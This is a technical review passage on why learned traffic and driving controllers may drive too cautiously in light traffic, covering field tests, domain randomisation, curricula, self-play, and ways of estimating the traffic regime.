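The field test that Jang and colleagues described in 2025 took place near Nashville in November 2022. Hired drivers circled two routes on Interstate 24, each about 7 miles long in one direction, generally between 6:30 and 9:30 a.m. The learned controller was meant to operate only westbound, the direction of the morning congestion. Drivers continued until they wanted to stop or the organizers called them back because traffic had cleared. The test therefore avoided most of the conditions in which excess caution would matter.

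Conditions varied over the week:

| Day | Cars | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | More than 80 with ordinary adaptive cruise control, 5 testing the learned controller | Several software faults in the test cars |
| Tuesday | No main fleet, 8 testing the learned controller | Bad weather |
| Wednesday | More than 80 with the learned controller | Speed planner offline for about 10 minutes, some eastbound positions identified as westbound |
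| Thursday | More than 80 with the learned controller | Speed planner slow or unresponsive |
| Friday | 100 with the learned controller | None listed |

Jang and colleagues count 100 Nissans on the Friday, but Lee and colleagues describe a fleet of 100 that also included Toyotas and Cadillacs. After drivers complained about comfort, the engineers had also restricted the set speed to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second, and always to between 20 and 73 mph. As in the first controller, hand-written limits partly determined how the cars drove.

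A system of 276 cameras tracked every vehicle along 4.2 miles of the highway. But nobody could observe the same morning's traffic without the controlled cars, and Jang and colleagues considered traffic too different from day to day to compare energy use directly. They instead grouped vehicles by distance behind the nearest controlled car, in steps of 50 m, using data from 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday to Friday.

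Vehicles closer behind a controlled car drove more slowly on average, varied less in speed and burned fuel at a lower rate. Jang and colleagues also measured the spread of speeds and accelerations among vehicles traveling below 23 m/s on Friday between 7 and 8 a.m. Their measure, the determinant of the covariance matrix, was 10.23 within 300 m of a controlled car and 14.40 between 300 and 600 m. Its square root, which is proportional to the area the data cover on a graph of speed against acceleration, was about 16% smaller for the closer group.

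Successful smoothing would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations, and Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary. All cars, including controlled ones, are closer together in dense traffic, so vehicles a short distance behind a controlled car are more likely to be in congestion, where speeds are low anyway. A slower car also tends to burn less fuel per second even if it uses no less per mile. The lower speeds could equally mean that the controlled cars were holding others up more than the smoothing required.

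They also found that speeds and accelerations formed two clusters on Tuesday, at about 10 and 30 m/s, as expected in stop-and-go traffic, but that the clusters were much less distinct on Friday. They warn that Tuesday's weather may have affected the comparison. Later work on the same highway has not supplied the missing data on light traffic either, because Ji and colleagues excluded holidays with light traffic from their study of waves in 2024.

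The field results do not include the gaps that the controlled cars kept or how often other drivers cut in. Cut-ins matter for judging caution because each one puts a new leader closer, and the car has to drop back to restore its gap. A long gap can therefore delay the car repeatedly, adding to the 4 seconds calculated above.

Evidence from other automated cars suggests that drivers do cut in closely. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo's automated cars with 3,172 ahead of human drivers. The gap was under 10 m in 68.0% of the cut-ins ahead of Waymo's cars and 51.8% of those ahead of human drivers, even though the Waymo cut-ins happened at higher speeds.

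## Training across traffic regimes

If a policy drives too slowly on open roads because it trained only in congestion, the natural remedy is to train it on open roads too. Researchers have varied the density of the training traffic, the order in which a policy encounters sparse and dense traffic, and how the other drivers behave. Most of them wanted policies that could handle heavier or less predictable traffic, so few measured how fast the trained policies drive when the road is nearly empty.

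### The objective and the training loop

Training at a single density *k* looks for the policy π with the highest average return J_k(π) at that density. Training across regimes looks for the highest average over a whole distribution of densities:

J(π) = Σ p(k) × J_k(π)

Here p(k) is the share of episodes that have density *k*, and the sum runs over all the densities in the chosen range. Domain randomisation puts this into practice with a simple loop:

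1. Draw a density from p, for example 20 cars per kilometre.
2. Fill the road. A 2 km stretch receives 40 cars, which drive under the human-driver model until their spacing and speeds settle.
3. Hand one car to the current policy and record its observations, actions and rewards until the episode ends.
4. After a batch of episodes at different densities, change the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average return.

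The next batch draws new densities. A policy that crawls along empty roads now loses reward in some of its training episodes.

### Why equal numbers of episodes can have unequal influence

Congestion can shape a policy more than light traffic does, even when training includes equal numbers of episodes from each, because learning algorithms usually average over recorded moments, not over episodes. When episodes cover the same distance, about 80% of those moments come from congestion, where cars move more slowly. Ending every episode after a fixed time would even out the samples, but cars in light traffic would then travel four times as far as those in congestion.

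Samples also differ in how informative they are, because a car in light traffic may go for minutes without facing a choice that matters. In the earlier example of the braking leader, slowing saves 1.5 points per encounter in congestion and loses 0.4 in light traffic, and the car cannot tell which regime it is in. If a congested episode contains 20 such encounters and a light one contains 5, slowing saves 30 points per congested episode and loses 2 per light one. Slowing therefore scores better on average unless light episodes outnumber congested ones by more than 15 to 1. With equal numbers of each, the policy would slow in every such encounter, just as if it had never trained in light traffic.

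In policy-gradient methods, an action changes the policy more when its return is further from the value function's prediction. If a mistimed merge loses 100 points and a minute of needlessly slow driving loses 2, merges will dominate the updates. Yan and Wu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, subtract a running average from each reward and divide the result by the running standard deviation of the accumulated reward, which makes training steadier. But using a single scale for all traffic levels leaves the ratio between the two penalties unchanged.

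Kreidieh, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic*, build an adjustment for density into the reward itself. Their cars train on rings of varying length, with the reward

r = −0.005 × (v − V(k))² − 0.1 × a²

where *v* and *a* are the car's speed and acceleration, and V(k) is the steady speed that traffic can sustain at density *k*. A car that falls 2 m/s short of the attainable speed loses the same amount on a crowded ring as on an emptier one.

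Traffic regimes should not always have equal influence on training. An engineer whose cars will spend 90% of their time on open roads may want p(k) to reflect that, while one who worries mainly about crashes may want more congestion than the cars will meet in use. Whatever the weights, a policy can maximize the average and still be too cautious in light traffic, because a gain in one regime can make up for a loss in another. Engineers need separate results for each regime to detect this.

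### Varying density on rings and at intersections

Wu and colleagues trained their ring policy at 81 to 100 cars per kilometre and tested it on tracks of 210 to 290 m, at densities of 76 to 105 cars per kilometre. At every density, including those outside the training range, the average speed of all the cars stayed close to the theoretical best. A network with no memory and only two layers of three units each achieved this.

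FollowerStopper, a hand-designed controller in the same comparison, shows how a fixed level of caution can slow traffic. It needs a target speed, and Wu and colleagues chose 4.15 m/s because that was the highest value that removed the waves on a 260 m track, where steady traffic can move at 4.82 m/s. On the 290 m track, the equations for the simulated drivers give a steady speed of about 6.2 m/s. A car that held to 4.15 m/s there would slow the whole ring to about a third below that speed. The learned policies had no fixed target and drove faster on longer tracks.

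This is good evidence that a policy can adjust its speed to density within congestion. Even the emptiest test track had almost three times the critical density for those drivers, so the experiment did not measure speed in light traffic.

Yan and Wu trained one policy for intersections without signals on 16 combinations of inflow from the crossing roads. They simulated each combination separately and pooled the results in every update. The automated cars learned to let groups of vehicles through in turn, much as traffic lights would. With a third of the cars automated, outflow came close to that of the best-timed signals. Inflows ranged from 400 to 1,000 cars an hour per lane, but Yan and Wu left out trivially low traffic, and at least one of the crossing roads always had 700 or more.

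The experiments measured outflow instead of speed, and outflow doesn't show whether cars are driving slowly in light traffic. If 400 cars an hour enter a road and no queue builds up, 400 an hour also leave it, whether they travel at 13 m/s or 6 m/s. Outflow was also the reward, apart from a penalty for collisions, so driving faster added little reward once the queues were gone. Adding quieter roads to the training would not have changed that. Training on a wider range of traffic can teach a policy to drive faster on open roads only if the reward there depends on speed.

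### Starting with sparse traffic

Bouton and colleagues kept their merging car from standing still by training it with a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that starts with easier ones. They began with 5 to 12 cars on the 150 m main lane and then increased the density. They defined dense traffic as 10 to 14 cars, so the first stage already mixed easy merges with some hard ones.

In this case, experience in light traffic made the policy less cautious in dense traffic. A car that has already reached its goal a few times has been rewarded for merging, so it is more likely to try when the gaps shrink. Bouton and colleagues could have rewarded forward movement at every step instead, but they found the curriculum more practical because complicated rewards often need a lot of tuning.

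Traffic in the first stage was light but slow. The other drivers wanted to travel at only 4 to 6 m/s, and cars at that speed need little room. With the standing distance and the value of T given earlier for German motorways, the critical density at 5 m/s would be about 71 cars per kilometre, while five cars on the main lane give a density of only 33 cars per kilometre. The policy therefore practised merging into free-flowing traffic, but at about 18 km/h.

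A curriculum that ends in dense traffic may also make the policy lose what it learned in the early stage. Bouton and colleagues trained each policy for 3 million steps, using updates drawn from a store of 400,000 past steps. If the last stage runs long enough to refill the store, sparse traffic no longer contributes to the updates. Keeping some light-traffic episodes until the end of training would prevent this. Bouton and colleagues timed merges only in dense traffic, so their tests could not show whether the finished policy hesitated on an emptier road.

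Kreidieh and colleagues used a curriculum that increased road length rather than traffic density. Training began with one automated car on a ring of 250 to 360 m, then continued on rings two, three and four times as long with two, three and four automated cars. Each run used a newly drawn length. Steady traffic on these rings moves at roughly 5 to 10 m/s, with about 60 to 80 cars per kilometre. On the longer rings, policies trained with the curriculum performed up to 10% better than those trained there from the start.

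The policies then drove, without further training, on a simulated mile of Interstate 210 in which 5% of the cars were automated. Some had trained with random cut-ins and departures, at half, one, two or four times the rate of lane changes on the simulated highway. Policies trained without these disturbances followed too closely and kept passing on stop-and-go waves, while those trained with them removed most of the waves. However, policies trained at four times the highway's rate also left large gaps in largely uncongested traffic, which lowered average speed and throughput.

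This result comes closer than those from Interstate 24 to showing that training conditions can make a learned car too cautious, because the reward and method stayed the same and only the frequency of the disturbances changed. As in the example of the braking leader, a hazard was more common in training than in use, and the cars continued to guard against it.

But the hazard was cars cutting in rather than density itself. All the policies trained on congested rings, yet Kreidieh and colleagues mention needless gaps only for the one trained with the highest rate of lane changes. If congestion alone caused these gaps, the other policies should have left them too. It is also unclear how much the gaps delayed traffic, because the main measure was the time cars spent stopped, which fell even as traffic slowed.

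### Choosing which conditions to train on

Training at every density takes a lot of computation, and some densities may be more useful to train at than others. Zhang and colleagues trained all 30 policies and compared them to find the best one for merging. Cho and colleagues' method trains at one setting at a time and uses the results so far to predict how policies trained at other settings would perform. It assumes that performance falls in proportion to the distance between the training and test settings, and next trains at the setting it predicts will most improve average performance.

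In a hypothetical example, traffic has a density of 10, 30 or 50 cars per kilometre. Each policy scores 100 at the density it was trained at and loses 1 point for each car per kilometre above or below that. A policy trained at 30 averages about 87 over the three densities, and one trained at 10 or 50 averages 80, so the middle density is the best one to start with.

Now suppose policies lose only 0.2 points per car when they move to lighter traffic, because skill at avoiding others carries over, as it did for Groot and colleagues' drones. A policy trained at 50 averages 96 and one trained at 30 averages 92, so the densest traffic is the best choice. A rule that treats moves to lighter and denser traffic alike would not lead to this choice.

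A score that depends mostly on collisions can also mislead, because a policy trained at 50 may score very well at 10 while wasting time there. Cho and colleagues' normalized scores, given earlier, do not show speed in light traffic separately. Their approach also produces several policies, so a vehicle needs a way to choose between them as traffic changes.

### Varying the drivers instead of the density

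Lin, Xie and Liu (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, randomised how the other cars drove but not the density of the training traffic. Each new simulated car received its own values for seven settings. Five belonged to the Intelligent Driver Model: the desired time gap (0.5 to 1.5 seconds), the top speed (7.33 to 9.33 m/s), the limits on acceleration and on braking, and the exponent that governs how acceleration fades near the desired speed. The other two set how keen the driver was to change lanes and how small a gap the driver would accept.

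One policy trained among identical drivers and another among randomised ones, each for 400,000 steps on a straight two-lane road 1 km long. Both were then tested in LimSim, a simulator in which the cars near the learning car plan detailed trajectories, with 1,000 runs per test. A run counted as a success if the car finished without a collision.

| Cars entering per second | Drivers in training | Average speed (m/s) | Average reward | Success |
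|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14, as in training | Identical | 16.39 | 187.10 | 98.9% |
| 0.14, as in training | Randomised | 15.83 | 202.48 | 99.9% |
| 0.18 | Identical | 15.89 | 189.85 | 93.9% |
| 0.18 | Randomised | 15.42 | 197.48 | 99.8% |
| 0.20 | Identical | 15.77 | 109.49 | 66.5% |
| 0.20 | Randomised | 15.17 | 191.51 | 99.9% |

At the highest inflow, the policy trained among identical drivers crashed in a third of its runs, while the policy trained among varied drivers hardly ever crashed. Varying the drivers' top speed helped most. When Lin and colleagues fixed top speed and randomised everything else, success in randomised traffic fell from 99.4% to 89.9%. Varying top speed may help because fast cars catch up with slow ones, so bunches and open stretches form even at a fixed density and the policy learns to handle both.

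The policy trained with randomised drivers was 3 to 4% slower at every inflow. At the training inflow, it would have needed about 2 seconds more to cover the kilometre. The slower driving seems to have been worthwhile, because the policy earned 15 points more in total, even though its lower speed would have earned about 11 points less if the speed reward applied along the whole road. It must have made up the difference through fewer collisions, which carried a 200-point penalty each, and smaller penalties for short gaps, jerky driving and lane changes.

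Lin and colleagues also trained a policy in LimSim traffic, which makes it the matched policy for the test at 0.14 and allows a stricter comparison. It scored 208.85, about 6 points more than the policy trained with randomised drivers, but succeeded slightly less often, in 99.6% of runs. Randomisation may have reduced progress somewhat without a comparable gain in safety. However, the 6 points could equally reflect comfort or spacing, and the results for the matched policy do not include its speed.

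None of these tests put a policy trained in dense traffic into light traffic. The training traffic had about 11 cars per kilometre, and the highest test inflow would raise that to about 16 if density grew in proportion to inflow. At the other drivers' usual top speed of 8.33 m/s, the critical density would be about 65 cars per kilometre, so all the tests took place in free flow. The study measured speed in light traffic only for policies that had trained in it.

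In a separate merging task, the policy trained among identical drivers had a success rate that fell from 95.9% to 91.9% as inflow rose, while the policy trained among randomised drivers stayed at 98% or more. The merging reward had no term for fast progress, and the results do not include speeds.

### Self-play at scale

In self-play, copies of the policy also control the other vehicles, so the traffic changes as the policy learns. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained this way in GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which vehicles differ in features such as turning radius and how closely they follow traffic laws. The policy trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving without any human data, and it outperformed specialized systems on three established benchmarks, including tests among recorded human drivers.

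The variety among GIGAFLOW's road users is limited. *SHRED* (2026), which presents a later self-play method, points out that they all share the same basic dynamics and the same way of generating destinations. They differ mainly because of extra inputs to a shared network.

GIGAFLOW's 1.6 billion km of simulated driving doesn't guarantee that most of the experience came from fast roads. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the simulator produces 42 years of driving per hour, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) gives the training time as ten days. If the simulator kept up that rate throughout, the average speed was about 18 km/h, including time spent waiting. Even a small share of the total distance could include a lot of open road, however. GIGAFLOW's main results are benchmark scores and the distance between incidents, and neither isolates speed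 in light traffic.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an effort to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. It cites GIGAFLOW's figure of more than 3 million simulated km between collisions or departures from the road, from a test in which the policy drove among copies of itself.

How well a driving policy performs can depend heavily on the other drivers in the test. Distelzweig and colleagues trained planners by self-play for up to 100 billion steps. The planners caused almost no collisions in traffic controlled by self-play policies, but their collision rate was about ten times as high among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and that rate did not steadily improve with more training. They conclude that scale alone does not teach a policy to handle unfamiliar drivers, and suggest that GIGAFLOW avoided the problem by training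 with many reward settings.

The BehaviorBench benchmark tests planners among several kinds of drivers, including aggressive and cautious ones. On 1,000 difficult scenes, a planner trained through self-play averaged 59.5 points out of 100 among self-play traffic, 46.5 among aggressive drivers and 40.1 among cautious ones. PDM, a rule-based planner, scored 20.8 among aggressive drivers but only 8.4 among cautious ones, who blocked its way by yielding.

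One network produces both the aggressive and cautious styles. Its inputs include ten reward weights, which the training program draws for each car in each episode, and the network learns to match its driving to them. An engineer could in principle use the same technique to set a car's caution separately for jams and open roads, without retraining the network.

BehaviorBench classifies scenes as difficult based partly on the number of road users within 40 m, but also on crossing paths and near-collisions, so it does not vary density on its own. The score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it depends on comfort and on how well the car follows its lane, so driving slowly does not lower the score if the car reaches its goal before the scene ends.

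Distelzweig and colleagues also ran a self-play planner on nuPlan, a benchmark that measures progress along the route. In ordinary scenes it scored 92.3 for progress and 91.5 for avoiding collisions, while PDM, a rule-based planner, scored 90.3 and 97.9. The self-play planner was therefore less cautious than PDM, although these results do not separate light traffic from dense.

### When the density estimate is wrong

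To randomise traffic density, an engineer must first estimate the range the car will meet. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that estimate is wrong in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. Their method, NOMAD, takes a policy trained on human driving in one city and continues its training by self-play on a map of another. When the policy was moved from Boston to Singapore, NOMAD raised the share of cars that reached their goals from 42% to more than 90%.

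NOMAD draws the density of each training scene from a distribution fitted to the new city. When Wang and colleagues introduced moderate errors into that distribution, the results hardly changed, but large errors clearly lowered the success rate. They argue that moderate errors had little effect because NOMAD uses density only to set up each scene, not to calculate rewards.

The tolerance may not extend from one traffic regime to another. Wang and colleagues describe the training scenes as ranging from sparse to dense, but the middle half of the Singapore scenes had only 0.24 to 0.54 vehicles per kilometre of lane. A typical scene had four vehicles on about 10 km of lane. Cars bunch together, so local density can be higher than this average, but the traffic is still far from a jam.

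The design nevertheless comes close to a cross-regime test. The policy trained with the correct density could serve as the matched policy, and a policy trained with a much higher density as the transferred one. However, Wang and colleagues do not report speed separately. They report success and realism, which measures how closely features such as speed and acceleration match recorded human driving. A low realism score could mean that a car was too slow, too fast or jerky.

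The success rate may reveal excess caution, because each episode lasts only 9 seconds and a car that drives too slowly runs out of time. With the correct density, 7.7% of the cars failed to reach their goals, and 6.5% ran out of time without colliding or leaving the road. If the share that ran out of time rose after training with too high a density, but not after training with too low a density, that would suggest excess caution.

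## Why a policy must be able to tell which regime it is in

Even a policy trained in both congestion and light traffic has to respond the same way to observations that occur in both if it can't tell which one it is in. Training favors the response with the best average score, which is often the cautious one because mistakes in congestion tend to lower the score more than delays in light traffic do.

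### Mixed training and the braking leader

In the earlier example, the car ahead brakes hard in 20% of encounters in congestion and 1% in light traffic. The policy loses 0.5 points for slowing early and 10 for failing to slow when the car ahead brakes hard, so slowing early is the better choice when the chance of hard braking is above 5%.

Suppose now that a share *m* of the training encounters take place in congestion. Without any cue to the regime, the chance of hard braking is

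0.20m + 0.01(1 − m) = 0.01 + 0.19m

This exceeds 0.05 when m is above 0.04/0.19, or about 21%. Above that share, the policy slows behind every leader, even in light traffic. Below it, the policy holds its speed everywhere, which suits light traffic but loses 2.0 points per encounter in congestion instead of 0.5. So no value of m produces a policy that responds well in both regimes.

More training does not solve the problem either. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, prove a general version of this. Suppose two environments produce the same observation, but one action is better by at least δ in the first and a different action is better by at least δ in the second. A policy that acts on that observation alone must fall short of the best action by at least δ/2 in one of the two environments, however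 much data it trains on. In the example, slowing is better by 1.5 points in congestion and holding speed is better by 0.4 points in light traffic, so δ is 0.4 and the policy loses at least 0.2 points per encounter in one of the regimes.

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) explains that the loss arises because the value function averages over the training conditions. With an even mix, the average penalty for holding speed is 1.05 points, which is wrong for both regimes.

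A density sensor would help even if it sometimes made mistakes. Suppose that it identifies the regime correctly 90% of the time, and that the car slows whenever it indicates congestion:

- In congestion, the average cost is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.65.
- In light traffic, it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14.
- With an even mix, it is (0.65 + 0.14)/2 = 0.395.

Without the sensor, the best policy slows everywhere and has an average loss of 0.50. With perfect knowledge of the regime, the best policy has a loss of 0.50 in congestion and 0.10 in light traffic, an average of 0.30. The sensor achieves about half of this 0.20 improvement.

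The benefit depends on the mix. The table shows the average cost per encounter for the best policy in each case.

| Congested share of encounters | Best response without a cue | Cost without a cue | Cost with a 90% cue | Cost with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold speed | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 20% | Hold speed | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 50% | Slow | 0.50 | 0.395 | 0.30 |
| 80% | Slow | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

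When 80% of encounters are congested, the best policy ignores the sensor and always slows. Even when the sensor indicates light traffic, there is a 31% chance that the traffic is congested, and slowing is the better choice whenever that chance is above 21%. The same policy is best whenever more than about 71% of encounters are congested.

An engineer could easily end up in that position by accident. In the earlier example, with equal numbers of congested and light episodes, 80% of the encounters were congested, so the policy would learn to ignore even a fairly good density sensor.

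### What wide training ranges do to robots

Roboticists have more experience with this problem. Engineers who train a robot in simulation often randomise its mass, friction and motor strength because they don't know the real machine's exact values. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) warns that a policy trained across very different conditions may favour actions that are safe in all of them, and so behave conservatively even on a normal robot. Similar warnings appear in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) and *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), although the measured results are more mixed.

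Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, compared three training ranges for walking at a commanded speed with a 1.8 m humanoid robot weighing about 100 kg. They varied many properties, including friction and the masses of the robot's parts.

| Training range | Variation in friction and mass | Error in forward speed (m/s) |
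|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ±20% | 0.3452 |
| Middle | ±40% | 0.2013 |
| Wide | ±60% | 0.2651 |

The error was about 32% larger with the wide range than with the middle range, and Cha and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning conservative behaviour. But the error measure doesn't distinguish walking too slowly from walking too fast, so it can't be used to confirm that explanation. Accuracy in sideways walking and turning hardly changed.

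The narrow range did worst, with an error 71% larger than the middle range's. The policies were trained in one simulator, and the middle range's error matches the figure from a test in another, so the narrow range may have left out differences between the simulators. The result favours a range that covers the conditions of use without going far beyond them. It does not support training a car only in congestion, because that narrow range would leave out the open road.

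*One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) offers clearer evidence of lost speed. It describes a single controller for racing drones of two sizes, tested in real flights at up to 10 m/s. Some randomisation made the controllers more robust, but too much made them fly more slowly. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found a similar pattern on simulated robot tasks, where randomising over a narrow range often gave better overall scores than no randomisation, but widening the range could undo the gain. Policies with lower scores may have learned less well rather than become more cautious.

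How the training or planning method combines the conditions also matters. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) studied a pushing task in which a planner simulated each possible action under several randomised conditions before choosing one. Judging actions by their worst outcome generally gave the worst results, which declined further as the number of conditions grew. Judging them by their average outcome did better, and judging them by their best outcome usually did best. Using the best outcome would be reckless for a car, because it ignores possible crashes. But the comparison suggests that planning for the worst case is a more likely source of excess caution than averaging.

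Lin and colleagues' study varied drivers instead of robot parts, and randomising the other drivers made the policy only 3 to 4% slower.

Lee recommends measuring a robot's important properties as accurately as practical and randomising only the remaining uncertainty. This works because a given robot has one mass to measure, but a car meets both congestion and open roads, sometimes within the same trip, so no single narrow range of traffic densities will suit it. The equivalent for a driving policy is to estimate the traffic regime while driving.

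### Measuring the traffic directly

The simplest cue to the current regime is the measured density or speed of traffic further ahead. *Self-Regulating Cars* (2025) uses a density threshold to separate free flow from congestion. That study trained its controller in light traffic and tested it in heavy traffic without further training, so it did not test the move from heavy to light traffic that might produce excess caution.

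Density is least informative near the threshold. In Tadaki and colleagues' experiment, the same number of cars sometimes flowed smoothly and sometimes jammed. Downstream speed distinguishes the two cases, because jammed traffic is slow at any density.

The measurement also has to be recent. The speed planner on Interstate 24 used averages about three minutes old. A car doing 100 km/h covers 5 km in that time, so it could reach the tail of a new jam before the data showed any slowing. If the simulator supplies perfect, instant readings during training, the policy will learn to rely on them too much. Training should include realistic delays and errors, so that the policy learns how far to rely on the readings.

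### Remembering recent traffic

A car without a density sensor can still gather evidence about whether it is in congestion from how the vehicles it follows brake. Suppose congestion and light traffic are equally likely at the start of a trip, and a leader brakes hard with probability 0.20 in congestion and 0.01 in light traffic. Each leader that doesn't brake hard multiplies the odds of congestion by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81, while each one that does multiplies them by 0.20/0.01, or 20.

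At first, the best response is to slow. After seven leaders in a row that don't brake hard, the probability of congestion falls to about 18%, below the 21% threshold, so the car can hold its speed behind the next one. A policy with memory could therefore be cautious at the start of a trip and less cautious on an open road, using the same sensors as a policy that always slows behind a leader.

But this calculation assumes that the regime never changes. After 30 calm encounters, the estimated probability of congestion is only 0.17%. If the car then reaches a jam and its leader brakes hard, the estimate rises to 3.2%, still far too low to make the car slow behind the next leader. A second hard-braking leader would raise it to 40%, but by then the car would have incurred the 10-point penalty twice.

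Ordinary domain randomisation could teach a policy to trust outdated evidence about which regime it is in. If the simulator draws one traffic density at the start of each episode and never changes it, old evidence is always as good as new, and a network with memory can learn to rely on that. Some training episodes therefore need to change from open road to congestion and back, so that the policy learns to discount what it observed several minutes ago.

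### Learning to estimate the context

Memory lets a network infer the regime but doesn't guarantee that it will. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell et al., 2025) tested this on five simulated control tasks with hidden properties, such as the mass of an object. The method trains part of the network to estimate the hidden property from recent movements, using the true value from the simulator as the target. The policy then receives this estimate as an input.

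The new method's average reward over the five tasks was 41% higher than that of DreamerV2, which it builds on and which already had a memory. The difference was largest when a robot arm had to sort objects by weight, the hidden property that determined where each object should go. DreamerV2 scored 168 on that task and the new method scored 555. But a standard algorithm without the extra estimate did better at throwing a ball, scoring 946 to the new method's 789.

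None of the tasks involved driving, but the technique would be easy to apply to traffic. A simulator always has the true density, which could be used to train a network to estimate density from the car's observations. The finished car would then need only its usual sensors.

Han and Feng tested a related method on a simulated driving task. The lead vehicle reproduced recorded speeds from standard driving tests. A simulated human driver came second, and the car controlled by the learned policy came third, with more simulated human drivers behind it. The policy had to damp the changes in speed passing down the line.

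Their encoder is a network that estimates the context, a short list of numbers with no fixed meaning that the policy takes as an input. The encoder uses a set of recent transitions, each consisting of an observation, an action, its reward and safety cost, and the next observation. It makes a rough estimate of the context from each transition and combines these into a single estimate.

The method chooses actions more cautiously when it has observed few transitions. It normally judges an action by its average predicted safety cost, but early on it considers only the higher part of the range of predicted costs. It includes more of the range as it observes more transitions, so the policy becomes less cautious without retraining.

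The table shows results under altered driving conditions. The safety cost, which had a limit of 20, is higher when gaps between cars close quickly. The last column compares the learned car's variation in speed with that of the car ahead, so lower values mean better damping.

| Method | Reward | Safety cost | Relative speed variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in normal conditions | 284 ± 276 | 31.0 ± 4.0 | 0.50 |
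| Domain randomisation | 405 ± 176 | 21.6 ± 4.5 | 0.60 |
| Pessimistic safety bound | 280 ± 200 | 18.5 ± 4.2 | 0.47 |
| Training against disturbances | 366 ± 181 | 27.8 ± 4.0 | 0.53 |
| Context estimate with adjustable caution | 365 ± 161 | 16.8 ± 3.3 | 0.47 |

Only the context method and the pessimistic method stayed within the safety limit on average, and the context method earned 30% more reward. An ordinary car-following rule scored 0.92 for relative speed variation, so the damping was substantial. Domain randomisation earned the highest reward but slightly exceeded the safety limit. It also beat training in normal conditions on both reward and safety, which is evidence that randomisation does not always make a driving policy worse. However, the rewards vary widely and combine speed with smoothness, so they do not show which method drove fastest.

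The hidden context in this experiment was the physics of the car and the road: mass, air resistance, engine response, braking power and tyre grip. It did not include traffic density, so the results support the general method but do not show that it can distinguish light traffic from congestion.

The method also assumes that the environment stays fixed while the car adapts to it. Han and Feng leave changing conditions, such as a sudden shift from dry to icy pavement, to future work. Changing traffic poses the same problem because their encoder ignores the order of the transitions. If the encoder used transitions from the whole drive, a few seconds of congestion after a long stretch of open road would be a small part of the evidence. The car would also have become less cautious by the time it approached the jam. Using only the latest transitions would make the estimate respond faster but cause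 more mistakes.

Large language models offer another way to adapt without retraining. *Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL* (2025) describes a driving agent that adapts through its prompts, tested at two and three times the usual traffic density. In a dense merging task, the agent's method was the only one that consistently finished while keeping a safe distance. Two of the other prompting methods proposed changing lanes far too late. The reported tests used denser traffic than usual, so they do not show whether the agent would speed up when traffic thinned out.

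### Separate policies with a switch

Engineers can train separate policies for congestion and light traffic and switch between them. Each policy then has a simpler task, but the switch must still recognise the regime, which takes the same information a single policy would need.

Yan and colleagues' motorway system contains up to 11 separate networks, which differ in the actions they can choose, not in the traffic regimes they handle. One network chooses among all four actions: speeding up, holding speed, slowing down and changing lanes. Four others each lack one of those actions, and six each lack two. If the first network's choice breaks a safe-distance rule, the system switches to a network without that action, and so on until a choice satisfies the rule.

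In the main density experiment, all the methods were trained with vehicles 10 to 20 m apart and then tested at six density levels, with spacings from 20–30 m down to 5–10 m. The 11-network system had almost no collisions at any level and kept a competitive speed. Ordinary reinforcement learning remained fast but became much less safe as traffic grew denser. This suggests that a rule based on distances and speeds can carry over between densities without identifying the regime. But the experiment didn't include a policy trained at the lightest level for comparison, so the system may still have been slower there than necessary.

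Yan and colleagues note that switching between different kinds of controller can cause instability and abrupt changes in driving. If the measured traffic density fluctuates around the switching threshold, the car may alternate between opening a gap and closing it. Engineers can reduce this by using two thresholds, for example changing to the light-traffic policy below 12 cars per kilometre and back to the congestion policy only above 17.

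Using the car's own speed to detect light traffic is risky, because the car may never go fast enough to trigger the switch out of its congestion behavior. This could have happened with the Interstate 24 controller. The speed of the traffic ahead is a better signal, because the car's policy has less influence on it.

The light-traffic policy also needs some training at the back of a traffic jam, since it will usually be in control when the car arrives there. If it was trained only on open roads, even a short delay in switching to the congestion policy could be dangerous.

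### Setting the driving style from outside

A person or a separate program could also set how cautious the car should be, through an extra input like the reward weights behind BehaviorBench's aggressive and cautious drivers. Lee describes a similar approach for robots, where an operator or planner can change the goal without retraining the policy. Such a policy is most dependable for goals that were common in training and can fail abruptly outside that range. For the same reason, a driving policy's training must combine every caution setting with every regime in which the car may use it.

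In the braking example, the setting could be the penalty for failing to slow. If congestion and light traffic are equally common and the policy can't tell which it is in, slowing is the better choice when the penalty is above 0.5/0.105, or about 4.8 points. A controller could therefore set the penalty to 10 points in congestion, so that the car slows, and to 4 in light traffic, so that it holds its speed.

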